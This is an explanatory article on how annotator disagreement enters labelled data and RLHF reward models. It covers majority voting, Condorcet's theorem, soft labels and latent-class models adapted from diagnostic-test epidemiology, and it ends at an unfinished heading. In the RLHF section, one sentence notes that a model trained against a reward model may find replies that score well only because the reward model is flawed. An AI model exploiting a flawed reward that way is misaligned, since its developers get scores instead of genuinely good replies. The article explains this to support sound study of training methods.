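# Annotator disagreement as information when there is no ground truth

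## Labels, reward models and the missing reference standard

Machine-learning systems learn much of what they do from labels. A label is a person's judgment about a piece of data, such as that a photograph contains a bird, a comment is toxic, or one reply is better than another. Annotators, the people who supply these labels, are mostly contractors and crowdworkers, and they often disagree about the same item.

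If annotators disagree about whether a photograph contains a bird, someone can look again and settle it. For many questions that developers now ask annotators, nobody has the right answer, but developers still have to turn the votes into training data. They can take the majority label, estimate which annotators are reliable, keep the proportions of the vote, or model each annotator individually. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, observes that machine learning mostly assumes a single correct label for every item. This assumption works for questions like whether a photograph contains a bird, but poorly for judgments of toxicity.

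### From comparisons to a reward model

A large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next word in a vast quantity of text. That does not by itself make it helpful or safe, so developers train it further, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages. The model begins by imitating replies that people have written. Annotators then compare replies that the model itself has produced, which is often easier than writing an ideal reply from scratch, and their choices train a second model, the reward model, to give any reply a numerical score. Finally the language model produces replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. A penalty keeps it close to its starting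 point, since a model that strays too far may find replies that score well only because the reward model is flawed. (Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the language model to the comparisons directly.)

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to keep telling their father, who has dementia, that his wife died last year. He keeps asking where she is, and each time he hears that she died, he grieves as if for the first time. Reply A advises gently changing the subject, and reply B advises kindly telling him the truth whenever he asks. Of ten annotators who compare the replies, six prefer A and four prefer B.

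To get from votes to scores, most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that an annotator prefers A depend only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *r*(*x*, A) is the score of reply A, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.4 gives about 60%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Training searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In practice it minimises the following loss, averaged over all comparisons, where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the reply that the annotator preferred and *y*<sub>l</sub> the other:

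$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this amounts to logistic regression on score differences. Adding ten to every score would not change the predicted probabilities, so a score on its own does not measure how good something is.

This loss treats a divided vote differently depending on how the votes enter the data. A developer can aggregate them into one majority label or pool them, making each vote a separate training example. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) call majority aggregation the standard practice and train reward models both ways. If the model were trained on the dementia question alone, the best fit to the pooled votes would put A's score ln(6/4), or about 0.41, above B's, and the model would predict the 60% that the annotators produced. With a majority label, the data would record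 only that A won, and the loss would keep falling however far A's score rose above B's. A real reward model shares its parameters across thousands of prompts and never fits one pair alone, but the majority label still pushes A's score further above B's.

Often only one annotator judges each comparison. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, had about 40 contractors rank between four and nine replies to each prompt. A ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, most comparisons went to only one contractor, so the data don't show whether other contractors would have agreed.

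Preference labels can also come from experts, other AI systems, or verifiers, which are programs that check whether an answer is correct. A verifier can run code or check a sum, but it can't check an answer to the dementia question.

### Judging a test when the best existing test is wrong

Epidemiologists have long worked on a closely related problem. To find out how often a new test for an infection is right, laboratories usually give the same patients the best test already available and treat its results as the truth. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) call this benchmark the reference standard and reserve "gold standard" for a reference that never errs. The counterpart in machine learning is the gold label, which is commonly whatever most annotators chose.

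Perfect reference standards are rare. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* gives some examples: the error rates of microscopists who diagnose malaria are usually unknown, doctors take tissue samples only when they already strongly suspect cancer, and latent tuberculosis has no gold standard. In *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, Walter and Irwig (1988) cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating diagnostic tests used no well-defined gold standard.

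*Defining the True Sensitivity of Culture for the Diagnosis of Melioidosis* (Limmathurotsakul, Jamsen and colleagues, 2010) uses a hypothetical population of 2,000 people, half of them infected, to show the effect of a poor reference. The existing test, a bacterial culture, detects 60% of infections and gives no false positives. The table sets out this example, assuming that the new test is equally likely to detect the infections that culture finds and those it misses.

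| | Infected, culture positive | Infected, culture negative | Not infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| New test positive | 570 | 380 | 50 |
| New test negative | 30 | 20 | 950 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of people who have the condition, here 1,000 of 2,000, or 50%. Sensitivity is the probability that a test is positive when the condition is present. The new test is positive for 950 of the 1,000 infected people, so its sensitivity is 95%. Specificity is the probability that a test is negative when the condition is absent. The new test is negative for 950 of the 1,000 uninfected people, so its specificity is also 95%.

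An investigator who relies on culture counts the 400 people in the middle column as healthy, which changes the results. The new test still appears to have a sensitivity of 95% (570 of 600), but its specificity drops to 69% (970 of 1,400), and the prevalence appears to be 30%. Of the 430 apparent false alarms, 380 are infections that culture missed, so culture's errors are counted against the more accurate new test.

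The invented figures are close to real ones. Culture confirmed melioidosis, a dangerous tropical bacterial infection, in 119 of 320 Thai patients whom doctors suspected of having it. Limmathurotsakul and colleagues then fitted a latent-class model, which does not assume that culture finds every case, and estimated culture's sensitivity at about 60%. Under the model, the estimated specificity of one blood test rose from 73% to 98%. Evaluations of AI tools have the same problem. *Accuracy of AI-assisted diagnostic tools for Schistosoma haematobium* explains that when software finds a parasite infection that the microscopist missed, the evaluation counts the finding as a false positive.

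All this carries over easily to annotators. Each annotator is treated as a test, "A is the better reply" replaces "infected", and an annotator's sensitivity is the probability of choosing A when A really is better. This relies on the large assumption that one reply really is better, regardless of what annotators choose. A patient either carries the melioidosis bacterium or does not, whatever any test shows, but there may be no such fact about whether a child should go on telling a father that his wife is dead.

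### What agreement measures

Without a reference, projects tend to report how often annotators agree with one another, and the figures for preference data are modest. InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of reward models to text, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues agreed among themselves only about 60% of the time when picking the best of four outputs, which they attributed to questions without an unambiguous true answer.

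Raw percentages of this kind are hard to compare, because some agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. If every option wins equally often, chance produces 50% agreement when annotators choose between two replies and 25% when they choose among four. The 73% at OpenAI then corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, and the 60% of Ziegler and colleagues to about 0.47, so the lower percentage represents, if anything, slightly better agreement after correcting for chance. Larger teams in which not everyone sees every item usually use a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha.

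Walter and Irwig stress that kappa changes with prevalence even when annotators' error rates stay fixed. Suppose two annotators flag toxic comments, each with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, and their errors are independent. Their kappa is 0.64 if half of the comments are toxic, but only 0.25 if 5% are.

High agreement doesn't prove that anyone is correct, either. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a study of television violence whose designers worked so hard to make the coding consistent that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category of violence as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coders agreed because they followed the same bad rules. People can also agree because they miss the same things. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary,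 2026) reviews 44 studies of AI systems that look for inflammation at the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference was a human reading of the same image, or the reviewers could not establish what it was. One commercial product had a sensitivity of 92.3% when compared with the consensus of people who read the same image, but 47.9% when compared with a three-dimensional scan.

Reward models, like that dental software, learn from human labels, but there is no scan to check those labels against. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on the preferences of four-fifths of their contractors. The models predicted those contractors' preferences 72% of the time and the remaining contractors' preferences 70% of the time. These figures measure agreement with contractors who agree with each other 73% of the time, not whether the preferred replies were better.

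### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement is error. Annotators get tired, misread, click the wrong button, or produce whatever labels pay best. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four language tasks. Errors probably account for only part of that, since people also change their minds.

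Unclear instructions also cause disagreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who judged which reply was better overall agreed 61.65% of the time. When the researchers asked about helpfulness and safety separately, agreement rose to 69.00% and 66.53% respectively. The single question had left each worker to decide how to weigh the two. Agreement may have risen partly because the separate questions left out that decision, on which people's values are likely to differ.

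Sometimes the item itself is ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues give the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server", a kind of database. One reply talked about being a server and the other displayed a command line, and both are fair readings of the request. The same team examined two datasets of preferences over chatbot replies, in which annotators diverged on 39% and 24% of the pairs, and sorted samples of these disagreements by cause. Differences of taste were the most common: how long the reply should be played a part in 38% of the disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other. Errors in the replies, which some annotators may have missed, played a part in 14% and 24%. (A disagreement could have several causes. Three of the authors also sorted the same examples independently and agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6.)

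Annotators also hold different values. One prompt in these data asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One reply rejected the idea and the other offered suggestions. Rewording the instructions would not resolve a disagreement between annotators over whether the question deserves an answer.

Finally, an annotator may have no settled opinion. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how the question is framed. Someone who has never thought about lying to a parent with dementia may form one view in the half-minute the task allows and a different one a week later.

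How much weight each cause deserves depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll borrow a scale from research on the coding of media content. Tasks at one end have directly observable answers, such as counting how often the name Susan occurs in a document, so a dissenting annotator has almost certainly miscounted. Guidelines can define the tasks in the middle well but still leave room for doubt, as when annotators say what a blurry photograph shows. People can do the tasks at the other end only by drawing on their own experience and beliefs, as when they decide whether a remark is sexist. Kraus and Kroll argue that disagreement on these tasks is information worth keeping, though some of it will still come from carelessness. Preference data for chatbots span the whole scale, because one batch of comparisons may contain an incorrect multiplication, a vague request and a moral dilemma.

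The dementia question belongs at the value-laden end, and any of the five causes could have contributed to its six-to-four split. Majority voting would record A as better and discard the four votes for B. A latent-class model would assume that one reply is truly better, estimate each annotator's error rate from their other labels, and weight the votes accordingly, so four reliable annotators could outweigh six careless ones. Soft labels would keep the proportions and train the reward model to predict that A wins 60% of the time. Perspectivist methods would keep the ten votes separate and learn to predict what each annotator, or each group of annotators, would choose.

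## The case for majority voting

Recording the dementia vote as a win for reply A discards the four votes for B. The best argument for discarding them goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how often a jury that decides by majority reaches the right verdict.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that one of two answers is correct, that each of *n* annotators picks it with the same probability *p*, and that their errors are independent. For an odd number of annotators, the majority is correct with probability

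$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If five annotators are each right 70% of the time, all five are right on 16.8% of items, exactly four on 36.0% and exactly three on 30.9%, so the majority is right on 83.7%. With three such annotators, the majority would be right on 78.4% of items, and with nine, on 90.1%. According to Condorcet's theorem, the majority's accuracy keeps rising towards 100% as the group grows, provided that each annotator is right more than half the time. If each is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy. Five annotators who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time.

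Majority voting can give the same labels as an ideal rule that knows the annotators' error rates and how common each answer is. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) proves when this happens for questions with two possible answers, assuming that all annotators share one error rate, below one half and the same for both answers. The two rules then agree on every item exactly when each answer is correct for a larger share of items than the error rate. With a 30% error rate, for instance, the rarer answer must be correct for more than 30% of items. Comparisons of two replies can easily meet this condition if software shuffles the order of the replies, because the first one is then better about half the time.

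Majority voting is not always the best rule when one label is rare, as "toxic" often is. If 5% of comments are toxic and annotators are right 90% of the time, a comment that two annotators out of three call toxic has only a 32% chance of being toxic, because harmless comments are so much more common. The ideal rule would label such comments harmless.

### When annotators share their errors

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that annotators err independently. If five annotators who are each right 70% of the time take the same mistaken rule from the same instructions, they err on the same items, and their majority is also right only 70% of the time. This can happen even if they never confer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists several influences that voters share and that make their votes go wrong together, including evidence, concepts and working conditions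 such as noise or heat.

In most annotation, annotators' errors are probably correlated but not identical. Suppose that five items in six are straightforward and the sixth is misleading, and that each annotator is right on 80% of the straightforward items but only 20% of the misleading ones. Each is still right 70% of the time overall. A majority of five is right 79.5% of the time. An unlimited number of annotators would reach only 83.3%, slightly less than five annotators with independent errors, because extra votes on a misleading item make the wrong answer more likely to win.

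*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) uses six datasets that have both crowdsourced labels and expert answers, so one can measure how much voting helps in practice.

| Task | Votes per item | Average annotator's accuracy | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling similar animals apart | 5.0 | 65.6% | 80.8% |
| Naming a song's genre | 4.2 | 73.3% | 69.7% |
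| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 10.0 | 83.6% | 89.3% |
| Judging whether a film review is positive | 5.6 | 77.1% | 88.5% |
| Naming the object in a small photograph (CIFAR10H) | 51.4 | 94.9% | 99.2% |
| Naming the object in a small photograph (CIFAR10N) | 3.0 | 82.1% | 91.2% |

Majority voting helped in five of the six cases. The exception is hard to interpret because the averages give each person equal weight, whether they labelled a few songs or hundreds.

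Majority voting can be much less accurate when annotators make the same errors. In the sentence task, the majority was correct 89.3% of the time. If ten annotators were each right 83.6% of the time and made errors independently, their majority would be correct about 99% of the time. Even if the typical vote was right only 75% of the time, the majority would be correct about 95% of the time if errors were independent. Some sentence pairs must therefore have misled many annotators at once, unless the experts were wrong.

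AI judges have the same problem, perhaps to a greater degree. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports on a panel of nine language models from seven families that judged how sentences relate to each other. Their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided only about as much information as two independent votes, and its majority was right 8 to 22 percentage points less often than a majority of independent judges would have been.

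### Simplicity, spam and single votes

Majority voting is also easy to run and to explain. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026), a protocol for labelling text with eleven language models, uses it partly because it needs no training data and has no settings to tune. More elaborate methods aren't always worth the effort. When Wullschleger and colleagues trained classifiers on their six datasets, some alternatives beat majority labels on F1, a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, but none significantly beat them on both F1 and calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right.

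Voting also gives some protection against spam. If one of the five annotators in the first example clicks at random, the majority's accuracy falls from 83.7% to 78.4%, the same as with three honest annotators. With only one annotator per item, every item assigned to the random clicker gets a random label.

The drawback of equal voting is that weak annotators can outvote a strong one. If an expert is right 90% of the time and two other annotators are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right only 79% of the time. A developer who knew who the expert was would use only the expert's labels.

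Much preference data, including most of what Ouyang and colleagues collected, has only one vote for each pair of replies, so there are no votes to aggregate within a pair. PRISM, a preference dataset with participants from 75 countries, gives each conversation to one person, as Jha (2026) notes in *Whose Gold?*. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two votes per comparison, so it could keep only a small part of one dataset. *ResponseRank* (2025) started with four votes per pair and kept one at random to imitate typical data collection. Even with one vote per pair, errors may still average out across pairs, since one model learns from all of them.

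### How wrong votes average out in training

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) studied this kind of averaging in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, with votes from a language model rather than from people. The model answered each mathematics problem 16 times, its most frequent final answer became the label, and answers that matched the label earned a reward. Because the problems had known answers, the researchers could compare this reward with a gold reward for correct answers.

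Each training step adjusts the model's parameters using a batch of problems, 256 in the main runs. Wilson and colleagues compared the adjustments produced by majority-vote and gold rewards by measuring the cosine between them, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. After they corrected for sampling noise, the cosine was 1, within the margin of error, on all five models they tested. The main model's first batch contained 76 problems with a wrong majority answer. On 82% of them, the majority-vote adjustment still made correct answers more likely, because the other problems in the batch outweighed the wrong label.

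The mathematics resembles Condorcet's. Contributions that share a direction add up in proportion to the number of problems, *B*, while unrelated errors partly cancel and grow only with √*B*. If each gold reward flips independently with probability ε, below one half, the expected adjustment is

$$\mathbb{E}[G] = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\, G_{\text{gold}}$$

With 30% of the rewards flipped, the model takes a step 40% as long in the same direction.

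Errors that follow a common rule change the direction of training more than random errors do. When the researchers flipped about 20% of the rewards at random, the estimated cosine stayed at about 1. When they flipped the same share by length, choosing the longest correct and the shortest incorrect answers, it fell to 0.29. With 31% flipped this way, it was −0.13, so training would have pushed the model slightly away from the gold direction.

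Even the majority-vote rewards, whose errors did cancel within each batch, were not as good as gold rewards over a whole run. At the start, the model's majority answer was correct on 74.7% of test problems. After 20 steps, this rose to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and 84.5% with gold rewards. The training runs were short and used only one model.

Applying this result to human preferences takes some guesswork, because no gold reward exists for the dementia question. If the result carries over, misclicks and lapses of attention should do little harm in a large dataset, even with one vote per pair. A habit that most annotators share, such as choosing the longer reply even when it isn't better, would not average out. This matters for reward models because Zhang and colleagues found that differences of taste about length were among the most common sources of disagreement in preference data.

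### What a narrow majority hides

A majority label is the same for a vote of 51 to 49 as for a vote of 99 to 1. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes on a single pair would give a score gap of 0.04 in the first case and 4.6 in the second, whereas training on majority labels pushes both gaps wider in the same way. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites a finding that language models trained on majority labels receive the same reward for a decisive choice whether or not annotators agreed.

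The margin of a vote is informative even when a correct answer exists. Suppose that one reply to the dementia question really is better, that each reply was equally likely to be the better one before the vote, and that the ten annotators are independent and each right 70% of the time. The chance that the losing reply is actually better is then 16% after a six-to-four vote and almost zero after a unanimous one.

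Condorcet's theorem also requires a correct answer that does not depend on the vote, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasises. A developer can supply that answer by defining the better reply as the one most users would prefer. *p* is then the share of users on the majority side. If 60% of users prefer A, a majority of five randomly chosen users will prefer A 68% of the time. If 51% prefer A, this falls to 52%, and the label is close to random. People also defend majority rule as a fair way to settle disputes, but that argument concerns legitimacy rather than accuracy.

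Annotators are rarely a random sample of users. Jha analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged each pair of replies. On 2,885 pairs, the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of those pairs. Averaging hid this disagreement, and Jha got the same ranking of six language models from either group's labels. With ten models, Jha estimates an 86% chance that switching groups would change at least one model's place.

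In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied how contested labels affect a classifier. They used HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts that three crowdworkers each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers disagreed on almost half of the training posts. On 42.6% of the disputed test posts, all three saw some harm but disagreed about whether it was hate speech.

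The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a small language model often used for classification. One learned from majority labels and one from the share of votes each label received. The third had a separate output for each of 106 annotators, and the researchers averaged these outputs to get a prediction. All three were right on 80% to 83% of the posts that annotators agreed about, but on only 55% to 58% of the disputed ones. When the models were wrong about posts on the border between hate speech and offence, the majority-label model was the most confident, averaging 71%, compared with 65% for the model trained on vote shares and 50% for the one with separate outputs.

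The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence against majority labels than it looks. On a disputed post, a model can only be scored against the label that two of three crowdworkers chose. Suppose that 60% of all potential annotators would call a post hate speech and 40% would call it offensive. If a panel of three split, it would favour hate speech 60% of the time, so a model that always predicted the wider majority's view would still score only 60%. The alternatives didn't do better either. Training on proportions made no significant difference, and the model with separate outputs had the lowest accuracy on disputed posts. The confidence figures are stronger evidence against majority labels, though averaging 106 outputs would tend to lower confidence on all posts, even easy ones.

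Muhumuza and colleagues argue that the disputes reflect different thresholds for hate speech, because annotators who chose different labels often highlighted the same words as their reason. They acknowledge that three votes per post cannot separate real differences from noise.

### When several answers are acceptable

A forced choice between two responses produces a winner even if annotators would have been happy with either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice. They had 20 Malaysian participants rate responses to 107 prompts on topics such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three AI-written responses, and three participants rated each response as acceptable or not. They could accept any number of the three, including none.

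On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses each won approval from a majority of the three raters. Chua and colleagues call the approved responses that a single-winner label would discard "hidden consensus". They interpret these responses as signs that several cultural, historical or regional ways of understanding a question can be valid at once.

The 79% needs a baseline, because participants were generous with their approval. They marked 625 of the 963 ratings as acceptable, or 64.9%. Suppose that every rating were an independent draw with that probability, *p* = 0.649, regardless of the prompt, the response or the rater. The chance that a response wins over at least two of three raters would be

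$$m = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.717$$

and the chance that at least two of a prompt's three responses do so would be

$$3m^2(1-m) + m^3 \approx 0.805$$

Independent ratings would therefore produce about 86 such prompts, and the study found 85. A stricter test gives a similar result. Two or more responses won unanimous approval on 23 prompts, and independent ratings would produce about 20.

The study does show that a single-winner label can hide how much people accept. In 70% of cases, a participant who read the three responses accepted more than one. On 44 prompts, two or more responses tied for the most approvals, so a tie-breaking rule decided the winner. It would usually be wrong to assume that the losing responses were unacceptable. A typical reward model learns from comparisons only to score the losing response below the winner, and that lower score may still be a good one. But the comparisons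 don't record whether the losing response was nearly as good or unacceptable.

Ratings with no cultural pattern would produce about the same number, so the 79% is not evidence of shared cultural frames. The baseline doesn't rule such frames out, since groups with different views could also produce these totals. Chua and colleagues offer some different evidence in the participants' written reasons. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, for example, all three raters accepted a response with pragmatic advice, and two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. This shows that people had reasons for accepting a second response, but not that their reasons followed cultural lines. To test that, researchers would need several raters from each community on every prompt, and this study assigned three at random.

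## Latent-class models: estimating accuracy without a reference standard

Latent-class models estimate annotators' accuracy from the pattern of agreement among them, so a developer can weight votes by accuracy without knowing the right answers. This weighting can stop weak annotators from outvoting a strong one. The models assume that every item has a true class that nobody observes (hence "latent"), and that annotators agree as often as they do because they are all responding to it.

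### Two tests in two populations

Suppose two tests each give a positive or negative result for the same people. The results fill a table with four cells, but the counts must add up to the number of people, so only three can vary freely. Those three counts can't determine the five unknowns, which are the prevalence of the condition and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that a second population solves the problem. It adds three free counts but only one unknown, its own prevalence, so there are six of each.

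The method needs three assumptions. The two prevalences must differ, or the second table only repeats the first. Each test must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, or the second population brings five new unknowns instead of one. Finally, the tests' errors must be conditionally independent: among people who have the condition, a mistake by one test says nothing about whether the other is also mistaken, and the same holds among people who don't have it. The share of population *g* that tests positive twice is then

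$$\pi_g\, Se_1 Se_2 + (1-\pi_g)(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2)$$

where π<sub>g</sub> is the prevalence and *Se* and *Sp* are sensitivity and specificity. The first term counts people with the condition whom both tests detect, and the second counts people without it whom both tests wrongly flag. The other cells have similar formulas.

Hui and Walter's example compares two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One population came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from the Missouri State Sanatorium.

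| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both tests negative | 528 | 367 |
| Total | 555 | 1,322 |

Treating Mantoux as the truth gives contradictory results for the Tine test. Tine's sensitivity would be 78% in the school district (14 of 18) but 97% in the sanatorium (887 of 918), and its specificity would be 98% and 91%, respectively. Hui and Walter's model fits both tables with a single set of error rates. It estimates a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 99.3% for Mantoux, 96.9% and 98.4% for Tine, and a prevalence of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium. On these estimates, Mantoux missed tuberculosis in about 31 of the 37 sanatorium patients whom only the Tine test flagged.

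The difference in prevalence helps separate the two kinds of error. Where hardly anyone is infected, most disagreements between the tests come from false positives, and where most people are infected, most come from false negatives. Hui and Walter also tried an older shortcut based on this idea, which treats Mantoux as perfect but estimates Tine's false-positive rate only from the school district and its false-negative rate only from the sanatorium. This gave 1.7% and 3.4%, close to the full model's 1.6% and 3.1%. The shortcut works only when the prevalences are this extreme, whereas the full model requires only that they differ.

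Hui and Walter checked the model's estimates against 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by bacterial culture. Mantoux had missed 3.0% of them and Tine 3.3%. The model, which did not use the culture results, had estimated 3.4% and 3.1%, well within the margin of error. This is encouraging, but the confirmed patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data, and they can only test the sensitivity estimates. Hui and Walter also suggest that independence is a reasonable assumption for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less obviously reasonable for Mantoux and Tine, which are both skin tests.

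The equations have a second solution, in which 97.3% of the school district and 28.3% of the sanatorium have tuberculosis. Both tests are then almost always wrong, with Mantoux having a sensitivity of 0.7% and a specificity of 3.4%. This solution swaps the infected and the uninfected and predicts exactly the same frequencies in every cell, so no amount of data can exclude it. Hui and Walter use prior knowledge to exclude it. They require the established test's sensitivity and specificity to add up to more than 100%, as they do for any test that does better than chance.

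With annotators, the equivalent assumption is that most of them are right more often than wrong. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits a latent-class model to the verdicts of AI judges and picks whichever of the two solutions agrees better with the majority vote. The method is meant to improve on the majority vote but still relies on it to decide which class is which.

Two annotators could replace the two tests, and comments from two forums could replace the populations, provided that toxic comments are more common in one forum than in the other. The model is harder to apply to comparisons of chatbot replies. If software shuffles the order of the replies, the first one is better about half the time in every batch, so the prevalences don't differ. A developer would have to define the classes differently, for instance by whether the newer model's reply is better.

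### Three tests in one population

A third test removes the need for a second population. Three tests have eight possible combinations of results, so seven frequencies can vary freely, and there are seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and one prevalence. Walter and Irwig count five unknowns and three free frequencies for two tests in one population, and nine unknowns and fifteen free frequencies for four tests.

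These equations have a short solution, although having as many equations as unknowns doesn't guarantee one. Let 1 denote a positive result and 0 a negative one. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> be the share of people who test positive on test 1, and *p*<sub>12</sub> the share who test positive on both 1 and 2. The covariance of the two tests, *c*<sub>12</sub> = *p*<sub>12</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>, measures how much more often they are positive together than if they were unrelated. For each test, let *J* = *Se* + *Sp* − 1, the difference between its positive rate among people with the condition and its positive rate among people without it. *J* is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a useless one.

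Under conditional independence, two tests vary together only because both respond to the condition. Substituting

$$p_{12} = \pi Se_1Se_2 + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_1)(1-Sp_2), \qquad p_k = \pi Se_k + (1-\pi)(1-Sp_k)$$

into the covariance makes most of the terms cancel and leaves

$$c_{12} = \pi(1-\pi)\,J_1 J_2$$

The other two pairs have the same form. Multiplying the two covariances that involve test 1 and dividing by the third removes *J*<sub>2</sub> and *J*<sub>3</sub>:

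$$J_1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}\;\pi(1-\pi)}}$$

A test therefore gets a high *J* if it agrees with the other two more than they agree with each other.

The prevalence π comes from the one piece of information still unused, which is how the three tests vary together. Let *t* be the average of (*Y*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(*Y*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>2</sub>)(*Y*<sub>3</sub> − *p*<sub>3</sub>), where *Y* is a person's result on each test. Under conditional independence it equals π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)*J*<sub>1</sub>*J*<sub>2</sub>*J*<sub>3</sub>. Dividing by the square root of the product of the covariances removes all three *J*s:

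$$V = \frac{t}{\sqrt{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}}} = \frac{1-2\pi}{\sqrt{\pi(1-\pi)}}, \qquad \pi = \frac12 \pm \sqrt{\frac14 - \frac{1}{4+V^2}}$$

If the tests do better than guessing, the minus sign is correct when *V* is positive and the plus sign is correct when *V* is negative. Each test's sensitivity is then *p* + (1 − π)*J*, and its specificity is 1 − *p* + π*J*.

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, solved the three-test case in this way and wrote that they had no intuitive explanation for why the prevalence depends only on *V*. One explanation is that (1 − 2π)/√(π(1 − π)) is the skewness of the hidden condition, a standard measure of how lopsided a distribution is. The skewness is large when few people have the condition and zero when half of them do.

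Walter and Irwig provide data for trying this. Three radiologists independently checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining around the lungs.

| Who reported thickening | X-rays |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,513 |
| Only radiologist 1 | 23 |
| Only radiologist 2 | 59 |
| Only radiologist 3 | 21 |
| Radiologists 1 and 2 | 12 |
| Radiologists 1 and 3 | 19 |
| Radiologists 2 and 3 | 11 |
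| All three | 34 |

The covariances are 0.0236 for radiologists 1 and 2, 0.0287 for 1 and 3, and 0.0232 for 2 and 3. The three-way term is 0.0156, so *V* is about 3.93 and the prevalence is 5.4%. The formulas give the error rates below, which match the estimates Walter and Irwig found by numerical search. The last column shows each radiologist's sensitivity when the majority label counts as the truth.

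| Radiologist | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sensitivity against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.5% | 98.9% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 96.5% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 99.0% | 84.2% |

Scoring each of the three radiologists against the majority label overstates their accuracy. If only one notices a real case, the majority label is "healthy", so the two who missed it count as correct.

However, the latent-class estimates are imprecise. A prevalence of 5.4% means only about 92 true cases, and the standard errors of the sensitivities are 11 to 17 percentage points. The data show fairly clearly that radiologist 2 raises more false alarms, but not that radiologist 2 misses more cases.

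With seven unknowns and seven frequencies, the model fits these data perfectly, so the fit can't show whether its assumptions hold. If radiologists 1 and 3 made the same mistakes, they would agree more often, and the model would overestimate their accuracy. For this reason, Pepe and Janes advise strongly against using the method with only three tests. The concern is greater for panels of AI judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points out that their overlapping training data and shared designs tend to produce shared errors. Adding a fourth test gives six more frequencies than unknowns, which allows a partial check of the assumptions.

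### An error table for each annotator

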